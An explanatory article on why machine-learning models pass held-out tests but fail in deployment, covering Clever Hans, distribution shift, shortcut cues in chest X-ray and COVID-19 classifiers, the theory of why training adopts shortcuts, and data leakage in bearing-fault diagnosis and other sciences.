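# Models that pass their tests and fail in use: hidden bias in training data and the cost of diagnosing it

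## What does it mean for a model to pass its tests and fail in use?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that spots defective parts, developers collect photographs of parts, have people label each one defective or good, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs mostly match the labels. The model can then sort photographs that nobody has labelled.

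Some models do well on every test their developers run but badly in actual use. One reason is hidden bias, a regularity in the collected data that the developers did not know about and that does not hold where people use the model. "Bias" here has its statistical sense, so it can involve any feature of the data, such as the colour of a table, as well as unfairness to a group of people.

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe the usual order of work. Developers choose a population, collect data from it and split the data. They train the model on one part, often setting some of that aside to compare versions, and keep the rest as a held-out test set, which they don't use until the model is final. Deployment, the use of the model on real cases, follows. The split matters because a model can score well on its training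 cases by memorising them, which does not help it on cases it wasn't trained on. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split as the "one simple trick" that all of machine learning depends on.

Testing a model on held-out cases assumes that training and test cases come independently from the same distribution, meaning roughly that one source produces both and yields each kind of case at the same rate. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes this assumption as fundamental, though practitioners often treat it as a minor detail. When it holds, every correlation in the training data recurs in the test data at about the same strength, so the score does not depend on whether the model has learned a cause or a coincidence. The score is a fair estimate of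 how the model will do only on further cases from that source. Suresh and Guttag point out that nothing guarantees that the population a model meets after deployment will resemble the one its developers used.

### What a test score estimates

Write $P$ for the distribution of cases in development and $Q$ for the distribution in deployment. A case is a pair: an input $X$, such as a photograph, and the correct answer $Y$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake, and the simplest one counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss of a model $f$ under $P$ is its average loss over all the cases $P$ could produce:

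$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

$R_Q(f)$ is the same average over $Q$. With the 0-or-1 loss, both are error rates. Nobody can compute $R_P(f)$ exactly, but the average loss on a test set drawn from $P$ approximates it. *Sample Complexity for Error Estimation*, a set of study notes on 1cademy, says that roughly 10,000 test cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

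More test cases from $P$ improve the estimate of $R_P(f)$ but not of $R_Q(f)$. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with a deliberately absurd example. A classifier of cats and dogs is deployed where the photographs look just as before, but every "cat" now counts as a "dog" and the reverse. A model with 95% accuracy under $P$ would then have 5% accuracy under $Q$. No test set from $P$ could reveal this, and neither could unlabelled photographs from $Q$, since they look the same as the old ones.

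Real differences are milder. Sculley and colleagues blame the broken assumption for the difficulty of moving models from research into production, but they also judge that traditional systems have often broken it "with only modest harm". Some gap between $P$ and $Q$ is normal, and it becomes serious when the model depends on something that holds in $P$ but not in $Q$.

### Clever Hans

Researchers often call such dependence a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten showed in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot, and he seemed to add fractions, read German and know the calendar. Von Osten charged no fee, and Hans often answered correctly for strangers too. A commission looked for tricks in 1904 and found none.

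In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes tests in which he varied whether the questioner knew the answer. The horse Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 when the men repeated the same sums knowing the answers.

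Pfungst next tested Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not, so the cue had to be visible. Pfungst found it by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and when Hans reached the right number of taps, they jerked their heads up by a tiny amount. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. The questioners did not know they were moving. Pfungst reports that a questioner could turn his back on the horse and still get answers, though retellings often place the cue in the face, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) does. Pfungst also produced wrong answers on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

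In all of von Osten's shows, Hans could see somebody who knew the answer, so another thousand shows from the same distribution would have gone just as well. The head movement was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the collected data but has no dependable link to the task. Pfungst discovered it only because he set up conditions in which the cue no longer predicted the right answer.

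### The dark table and the light conveyor

Suppose a manufacturer collects a set of photographs, half of defective parts and half of good ones. Nobody notices that 95% of the defective parts are on a dark table and 95% of the good parts are on a light conveyor. Training produces two candidate models. The background model classifies a part as defective whenever the background is dark, and it is right 95% of the time. The surface model uses the surface of the part and gets 85% of each class right, because scratches are harder to detect than the background. The held-out test set has the same mix of backgrounds, so the background model scores ten percentage points higher and the manufacturer installs it.

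At a new plant, every part lies on a light conveyor, and 200 of 10,000 parts (2%) are defective. The background model classifies all 10,000 as good, so it finds no defects but is 98% accurate, three points better than in testing. The surface model finds 170 of the 200 defects and wrongly flags 1,470 good parts, which makes it 85% accurate.

Accuracy doesn't show the failure here, but a few other measures do. A false negative is a defective part that the model calls good; the background model makes 200 of these and the surface model 30. Sensitivity is the share of defective parts that the model finds. Positive predictive value is the share of parts the model calls defective that really are. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random defective part above a random good one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than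 guessing, and 1 is perfect. The values below assume that each model gives a score of 1 for "defective" and 0 for "good".

| Measure | Background model, test set | Background model, new plant | Surface model, test set | Surface model, new plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 98% | 85% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| Positive predictive value | 95% | undefined (no alarms) | 85% | 10% |
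| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The surface model's positive predictive value drops from 85% to 10%, although the model itself has not become worse. Defects are rarer at the new plant, so most of its 1,640 alarms are false. A team that looked only at positive predictive value would wrongly blame the surface model, which is the better of the two.

Whether the surface model is better, though, depends on how bad a missed defect is compared with a false alarm. If every mistake counts equally, the background model is better even at the new plant, with 200 errors against 1,500. The surface model catches 170 more defects but raises 1,470 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed defect is more than about 8.6 times as bad as a false alarm. That is surely true for brake parts but may not be for bottle caps.

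Dive into Deep Learning describes a real case close to this set-up, in which a start-up was developing a blood test for a disease mainly of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol, but none of these would separate sick from healthy among real patients. The book's authors told the company this and doubted that conventional methods could correct the data. By then the company had wasted a significant sum of money.

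### Input shift and relation shift

Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) follows a common practice and divides these shifts into two kinds. In an input shift, the mix of inputs $X$ changes while the relation between $X$ and the correct answer $Y$ stays the same. In a relation shift, that relation changes. The paper's running example is a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The drop could come from an input shift, if Maryland has more people of kinds that the model predicts poorly or that were missing from its training data. It could also come from a relation shift, if people with the same recorded demographics have different chances of having a job in the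 two states.

The repair depends on the kind of shift. Developers can respond to an input shift by giving more weight to the training cases that resemble the new population, or by collecting the kinds of cases they lacked. A relation shift may make the old labels misleading, in which case developers need new labels from the place of use, or an extra input that restores a stable relation.

Whether the new plant presents an input shift or a relation shift depends on how one describes the input. Suppose an expert could always tell from the photograph whether a part is defective. If the input is the whole photograph, the change is purely an input shift: a scratch still means a defect, but all defective parts now lie on a light conveyor, up from one in twenty. If the input is the background alone, which is all the background model uses, there is a small relation shift, because the share of parts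 on a light background that are defective has fallen from 5% to 2%. At a plant that used dark tables for everything, the share on a dark background would fall from 95% to 2%. The same model would call every part defective, and people would quickly notice. Cai and colleagues allow for this by letting the analyst replace $X$ with any summary of it, including the features a model has learned. They also stress that one can compare the two relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both places. No part at the new plant lies on a dark table, so one cannot tell from its data what share of parts on a dark table would be defective there.

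*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a theorem for yes-or-no classifiers that covers both kinds of shift. The error rate under $Q$ is at most the error rate under $P$, plus a distance between the two input distributions, plus a term for how far the correct labelling differs between them. The distance is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of inputs. In the factory example, dark backgrounds make up half of $P$ and none of $Q$, so the distance is at least 1 and the theorem permits an error rate of 100%. According to the paper, this distance cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The paper also gives a bound with a narrower distance that developers can estimate from unlabelled cases, but that bound includes the combined error, under $P$ and $Q$, of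 the best single model for both, which requires labels from $Q$ to calculate. A guarantee about deployment therefore requires either labelled cases from deployment or an assumption about how deployment resembles development.

### Overfitting, later change and software faults

Three other troubles also leave a team with good scores and a bad product. Overfitting is the most familiar. An overfitted model has fitted accidents of its particular training cases, accidents that do not recur even in fresh data from the same source. A held-out test set exposes it: the training score is high and the test score is low. The background model has no such gap, because dark tables go with defects in both sets. Developers can also overfit to the test set itself by trying many models against it, but Sculley and colleagues recount, with some surprise, that this has mattered less than people feared. Image classifiers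 kept much the same ranking on brand-new data as on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection that thousands of papers had reused. (Data leakage, where information available only in development inflates the score, is a closer relative of hidden bias.)

A model can also work well at launch and fail later because the world changes. Dive into Deep Learning gives the examples of a spam filter that works until spammers write new kinds of message, and a shop's recommender that keeps offering Santa hats after Christmas. A hidden bias is there from the start, and labelled cases from the place of use would reveal it on the first day unless it caused no errors there yet. In that case, the later failure is easy to mistake for the effect of a change in the world. If a factory's routine put nearly all defective parts on the dark table before they were photographed, the background model would work there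 for years, until somebody replaced the table. The new table would then seem to be the cause of the failure, although a model that used the part's surface would have kept working.

Finally, the live system may not be running the model that passed the tests, or may be feeding it altered inputs. An engineer may have installed an old version, or the live software may swap the colour channels of each photograph. Engineers call this kind of difference in how inputs are prepared training-serving skew. With a hidden bias, the software works as designed. To check for these software faults, engineers can send the original test photographs through the whole live system, starting from the raw image files. If 95% of the answers are still right, the software is working as it did in testing, and they have to look at the data instead.

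## How does a hidden bias get into the data and then into the model?

Hidden biases usually arise unintentionally from how people gather, process and label their cases, as when defective parts were put on a dark table in the factory example. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, lists examples including hospital identifiers in medical scans, patterns in the prompts given to language models and the noise of particular sensors. Chest X-rays offer some of the clearest cases, because researchers can train a model at one hospital and test it at another.

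### Pooled sources

Developers who need more cases often combine data from several sources. If a disease is more common in one source than in another, anything that identifies the source also predicts the disease.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) covers 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on the Indiana ones. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its score is wide (0.745 to 0.885), but all of it lies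 below 0.931.

The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part of the test set and 0.733 on the NIH part. The pooled score can be higher than both because AUROC compares pairs of cases, and pooling adds pairs from different hospitals. In nearly three quarters of the possible pairs in the pooled test set, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the patient without it was from NIH, so the hospital alone was enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that ranked X-rays by hospital, ignored the image, and scored 0.861.

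The X-rays contained information about where they came from. A second network, trained to identify the hospital system, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the tokens would not have helped much. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, the network could identify NIH with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 regions, on average.

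To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was inflating the score, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In each dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, same two systems | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
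| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on data from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to do on data from Indiana. Because the researchers set the rates themselves, this result is much stronger evidence of a cause than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815.

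Pooling may well have improved the model's performance in Indiana, where it scored 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the models trained on NIH or Mount Sinai data alone. Those differences are uncertain because there were so few cases. But pooling inflated the test score, which greatly overstated how well the model would perform in Indiana.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams pooled data in a more extreme way, taking all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020 preprint; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their positives were 408 images that a public repository had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their negatives came from NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays. The resulting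 models did very well on held-out images from the same collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

To check whether the gap arose because the Spanish positives included infected people whose lungs looked normal, DeGrave and colleagues counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, and the gap remained. They also swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

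Collecting both classes in one region did not solve the problem. Models trained on the Spanish data also did well on held-out images from the same dataset and badly on images from other sources. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, in different years, so the classes still differed in ways a model could exploit. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) is more encouraging about careful collection. It found that image sharpness and contrast could predict the label in COVIDx, an early open dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three datasets may still contain other cues that predict the label.

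Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a similar COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model that had learned to match medical images with their captions. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. All of the COVID-19 images and some of the negatives came from the public repository, and the other negatives came from NIH. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives) of 88.6%.

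The classifier got all 45 NIH test images right but wrongly flagged 10 of the repository's 25 negatives, a false positive rate of 40%. With only 25 images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 61%. The overall score was a poor guide, because a rule that called every repository image positive and every NIH image negative would have reached 82% without any medical knowledge. The researchers found that when PubMedCLIP represented two COVID-19 X-rays as similar, the cause was often writing that appeared on both images.

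### Routines within one source

Images from a single hospital can still differ between departments. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of scanner could help to predict pneumonia. The researchers noticed all this only when they looked through the images by hand.

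Treatment also leaves traces in X-rays. Many of the NIH X-rays labelled with a collapsed lung show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the tube and then miss a collapsed lung in emergency patients who don't have a tube yet. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, such a model might still pass a test at another hospital.

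In text, the people who write the examples can introduce the cue. One standard language task gives a model two sentences and asks whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. According to *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* (2019), models given only the second sentence do significantly better than always guessing the most common answer. These models can't compare the two sentences, so the wording of the second must hint at the answer. This is probably because people asked to write a contradiction tend to use certain words, such as "not".

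### A label that stands for something else

Sometimes the bias is in the label itself. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but databases don't record need directly, so the developers trained the system to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year.

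Sick people use more care, so costs track illness, but less closely for people who have trouble getting care. Among 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The system therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, even though it did not use race as an input. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

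A test of the cost predictions would have found little wrong. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so costs were about the same at a given score. Unlike the bias in the X-ray cases, this bias does not depend on moving the model to a new place, because the recorded label was already the wrong answer at the hospital where the data came from.

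Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect of the label by training new models on the same hospital's records. When the label was cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 26.7%. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the programme's threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which no model knows in advance, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the disparity than as an estimate of what a new label would achieve.

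### Why training adopts the bias

Training reduces a model's average loss on the training cases. Any cue that predicts the label helps reduce this loss, which doesn't measure whether the cue will still work next year.

In the factory example, suppose a model can use both the background, which indicates the right class for 95% of parts, and the surface, which does so for 85%, and that the two cues err independently within each class. Also assume that the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The best model then adds the evidence from the two cues in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a defect to the probability of no defect. The background contributes $\pm\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx \pm 2.94$ and the surface $\pm\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx \pm 1.73$.

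When the cues conflict, the model follows the background. A scratched part on a light conveyor gets a score of $-2.94 + 1.73 = -1.21$, which is a 23% chance of a defect, so the model classifies it as good. At the new plant, where every conveyor is light, it would classify every part as good. Training worked correctly here, because 23% is the correct probability in the data the manufacturer collected.

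This argument holds only if the surface is an unreliable cue. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that models also use backgrounds in tasks where the object's shape fully determines the answer. They asked why a model would use a shortcut it does not need, and found two mechanisms that appear even in very simple classifiers.

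### Geometric skew

Let $y$ be $+1$ for a defective part and $-1$ for a good one. Let $x$ be a measurement of the surface whose sign always matches $y$. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a dark background and $-1$ for a light one, and suppose $s$ matches $y$ in 95% of cases. A linear classifier computes $h = wx + vs$ and predicts a defect when $h$ is positive. The weight $v$ measures how much the classifier relies on the background as a shortcut.

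Many settings of $w$ and $v$ get every training case right. Under common conditions, gradient descent (the standard training procedure, which repeatedly nudges the weights to reduce the loss) gradually approaches one of them, the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest $w^2 + v^2$ for which $y \cdot h$ is at least 1 on every training case.

If $x$ is always exactly $+1$ or $-1$, the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. Cases with the usual background require $w + v \geq 1$, and cases with the unusual one require $w - v \geq 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both are $w = 1$ and $v = 0$. This is true no matter how rare the unusual cases are, as long as there are some.

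Real parts are not all equally clear, and a large group of parts will usually include harder cases than a small one. Suppose the least clear part with the usual background has a surface measurement of size 0.2, while the least clear of the few with the unusual background has one of size 1. The two requirements become:

$$0.2w + v \geq 1, \qquad w - v \geq 1$$

A classifier that uses only the surface needs $w = 5$, so $w^2 + v^2$ is 25. With $w \approx 1.67$ and $v \approx 0.67$ it is only about 3.2, so the max-margin classifier uses the shortcut. It relies on the background to classify the many unclear parts in the large group, and a modest weight on the surface is enough for the few clear exceptions. At the new plant, a defect with $x = 0.2$ on a light conveyor scores $1.67 \times 0.2 - 0.67 \approx -0.33$, so the classifier misses it. It misses every defect on that conveyor with $x$ below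 0.4, although a classifier that used only the surface would have caught them all.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions without the shortcut, divided by the size needed to classify all the cases without it. If the shortcut takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, then

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\leq\; v \;\leq\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

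In the example $r$ is 0.2, and $v$ does lie between 0.11 and 4. As exceptions become rarer, $r$ shrinks towards 0 and the lower bound on $v$ rises towards 1. In collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, the researchers also observed that larger datasets need larger weights. The theorem does not explain this, but they suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases.

Their geometric argument also explains a stranger failure. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs that were mostly tinted blue, with a minority tinted green. The tint had nothing to do with the animal, yet when they tinted every test photograph green, accuracy fell by at least about 20 percentage points. They attribute this to a correlation between the label and a difference between the colour channels that nobody would see by looking at the pictures.

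### Statistical skew

The other mechanism comes from stopping. Gradient descent may take extremely long to reach the max-margin classifier, and nobody trains for ever.

In the earlier case where $x$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, the max-margin classifier has $v = 0$. Let $p = 0.95$ be the share of cases in which the background matches the label, and let the loss on each case be $e^{-y \cdot h}$. Both weights start at zero, so every case has the same loss and contributes equally to the first step. The surface always matches the label, while the background contradicts it in 5% of cases, so the first step raises $v$ by $p - (1-p) = 0.9$ for every 1 that it adds to $w$.

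After that, the exceptions have the larger losses and pull $v$ back harder. It stops rising when the two pulls cancel:

$$p\,e^{-v} = (1-p)\,e^{v}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 1.47$$

The weight on the surface never stops growing, so the shortcut's share of the decision shrinks. It shrinks slowly, because the steps get smaller as the loss falls and $w$ grows only with the logarithm of the training time. Reducing $v$ from 20% of $w$ to 10% takes about 1,600 times as much training. Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds of the same form for a wider class of tasks, in which a stronger correlation means a slower decline.

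In this small example, the classifier still gets the exceptions right because $w$ stays larger than $v$. But its margin for error is smaller, so a darker table or a fainter scratch in use could change its answer.

To separate this effect from geometric skew in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of images, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicates add no harder cases, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still performed worse when the shortcut changed. The same reasoning suggests that repeating the rare exceptions in the training data is only a partial remedy, because it can balance the counts but cannot supply the unclear exceptions that the data lacked.

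### The preference for simple features

Nagarajan and colleagues review other theoretical work on tasks where the shortcut and the proper feature both predict the label perfectly but the shortcut is simpler. Models trained by gradient descent then tend to use the shortcut. In the factory, the shortcut is simpler because a photograph's average brightness is enough to tell a dark table from a light conveyor, whereas a scratch can have any position, length or angle.

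When a model learns one feature early, it learns others more slowly. With the logarithmic loss, each case pulls on the model in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. At the start, this probability is 0.5 for every case. Once the model has learned the background, the probability is 0.05 for the 95% of parts that fit the pattern and 0.95 for the rest, an average of 0.095. The pull towards a perfectly reliable surface feature is then less than a fifth of what it was at the start.

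A common rule for when to stop training can make this worse. Zech and colleagues, like many developers, ended training when the loss on a set of validation cases stopped improving. If those cases share the training data's bias, the loss may level off while the model still relies mostly on the easy cue.

Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation. In the linear examples above, the surface feature is as simple as the background feature and predicts better, but the classifier still uses both. Choosing a simpler model does not reliably help either. DeGrave and colleagues repeated their COVID-19 experiment with an older, smaller network and with a logistic regression, and the gap between internal and external performance was no smaller.

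### Is the data or the learning method to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the errors they found come more from the way foundation models learn than from the data. As part of their evidence, they compared three such models on photographs of trucks and fish. CLIP, the general-purpose model that PubMedCLIP is based on, learned by matching images from the internet with their captions. Writing in an image is often a good clue to its caption, and CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned by giving similar representations to two crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle tends to appear in both crops, and in pictures of people with fish, these models responded to the person and barely to the fish.

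These habits lowered accuracy. When the researchers put a logo on every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while that of one built on SimCLR barely changed. On fish pictures that all contained people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins. An ordinary network trained on labels lost 2 percentage points on the fish pictures and less than 1 on the truck pictures.

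So the learning method matters, but the truck comparison does not isolate its effect, because CLIP also learned from different images. Their factory inspection experiment is better evidence, because that model trained only on pictures of good parts and so had no labels that a cue could predict. The X-ray experiment is weaker evidence, because PubMedCLIP's sensitivity to writing would probably have done much less harm if positive and negative X-rays had carried the same kinds of writing. Zech and colleagues kept the network the same and changed only the pneumonia rates, which made the gap appear and disappear.

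In research by Haynes on COVID-19 X-rays, models first trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs learned shortcuts when trained further on small COVID-19 datasets. Models first trained on other chest X-rays lost significantly less performance on new datasets and depended less on areas outside the lungs.

For classifiers trained on pooled, labelled data, the evidence suggests that hidden bias comes mainly from the data, though the learning method affects how heavily the model relies on the cues it finds there. Kauffmann and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to teams that build on somebody else's foundation model. If that model has largely discarded the features of fish, even a mild correlation in the team's own pictures can determine the answer, because the classifier has little else to use.

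## Why do good test scores fail to reveal the bias?

Developers usually build a held-out test set by shuffling all their cases and setting some aside. Shuffling guards against an unlucky split, but it also copies any regularity in the collection into the test set. In the factory example, 95% of the defective parts lie on the dark table, so a random test set with 1,000 defective parts will have about 950 there, usually between 936 and 964. If many of the collected cases come from one object or one person, a random split can make the score wrong even for new cases from the same source.

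### Recognising the bearing instead of the fault

Bearings let a machine's shaft turn smoothly, usually on balls that run between an inner and an outer ring. Damage to a ring or a ball changes how the bearing vibrates, so engineers train models to diagnose faults from vibration recordings. Public datasets for this task contain many recordings but few bearings, because a laboratory typically records each bearing several times. Developers then cut the recordings into short segments.

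*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when recordings of the same bearing end up in both the training set and the test set. Each bearing has its own vibration patterns and, in most of these datasets, only one fault label, so a model can give the right answer by recognising the bearing, without having learned which vibrations the fault causes. This is data leakage, because the shortcut does not work in a factory, where maintenance crews replace old bearings with ones that were not in the training data.

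Splitting the segments at random causes this problem, and so does the seemingly stricter method of training on recordings made under some motor loads and testing on recordings made under others. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) points out that the field's standard dataset, from Case Western Reserve University, uses the same faulty bearings at every load.

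Vieira and colleagues first show the effect in a simulation with 48 bearings, half of them faulty, and 40 samples from each. Each sample has 51 numbers. Three are fault features, which average 1.5 for a faulty bearing and 0 for a healthy one. The other 48 are identity features, one per bearing, and each averages 8 for its own bearing. Every number also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

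Identity features are useless for a bearing that was not in the training set. The best possible rule for a new bearing is to average the three fault features and report a fault if the result is above 0.75, halfway between 0 and 1.5. The noise in an average of three numbers has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3}$, so the highest accuracy any model can expect is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.75}{1/\sqrt{3}}\right) = \Phi(1.299) \approx 90.30\%$$

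where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. When the test samples came from the training bearings, the measured accuracy went above this ceiling.

The leaky test also scored the wrong model higher. That model was logistic regression, which can give a separate weight to every identity feature. The alternative, a small decision tree, could check only three features in a row, so it had little capacity to memorise bearings. On new bearings, the tree did better than logistic regression whenever training included at least four bearings.

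### Changing only the test set

Earlier researchers had seen scores on real recordings fall sharply when they stopped the leak. Rosa and colleagues recount one case in which accuracy fell from 95% to 53%. But stopping the leak meant keeping some bearings out of training, so part of the fall could have come from the model having fewer bearings to learn from. Vieira and colleagues removed this ambiguity by scoring the same trained network on several test sets. The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over the types of fault, for networks that received the frequency spectrum of each recording.

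| Source of the recordings | New bearings | Training bearings under a different condition | Unused parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Ottawa | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Paderborn University | 0.61 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Case Western Reserve University | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Case Western networks each learned from three recordings, one per type of fault, and still scored almost perfectly when the same bearings ran under other loads. Their score dropped to 0.64 on new bearings, but those bearings also had faults of a different size, which may explain some of the drop. The Ottawa gap is small, probably because the researchers replaced only some of the test recordings with leaky ones, and because the Ottawa laboratory had recorded each bearing both healthy and damaged, so identifying the bearing does not reveal whether it is damaged. The clearest evidence comes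 from Paderborn, where the same networks scored 0.61 on new bearings and 0.92 on familiar bearings in an unfamiliar operating condition.

Leakage would also have misled a team choosing the input for its Paderborn model. On familiar bearings in a new condition, the frequency spectrum scored higher than the envelope spectrum (0.92 against 0.88). The envelope spectrum is a processed signal that brings out the repeated knocks of a damaged bearing. On new bearings, it scored much higher than the frequency spectrum (0.77 against 0.61).

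A few other studies appear to have split the Paderborn data strictly by bearing and still report high accuracy, including 98.3% in the dataset's original paper. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce those results. Other models may perform better than theirs on new bearings, but that would not explain why one unchanged network scores so differently on two test sets.

To see how common the problem still is, Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025, ten of them chosen at random from suitable papers in a leading mechanical engineering journal. Eight papers used a random split, nine split by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. None described a split by bearing. All 18 reported results above 94%, and 17 of them above 97%. The sample is small, but it agrees with an earlier review they cite, which found designs open to this bias in 40 of 41 papers that used the Case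 Western data.

### Leakage in other fields

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) compiled 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that found errors in 294 papers, with leakage among the problems in every field. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 41 papers reporting such errors in 648 papers across 30 fields. One review of research on predicting court decisions accounts for 156 of those 648 papers.

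These totals come only from fields where someone looked for leakage, so they do not give the share of all papers that have it. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound. Most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code, which may contain further errors.

They describe eight types of leakage. Some are simple mistakes, such as having no test set or leaving duplicates in both the training and test sets. Another is giving the model an input it should not have, such as a patient's blood-pressure medicine when the task is to predict high blood pressure, or an antibiotic order when the task is to predict sepsis. The bearing case belongs to a type they call non-independence, which also covers medical studies with images of the same patient in both sets.

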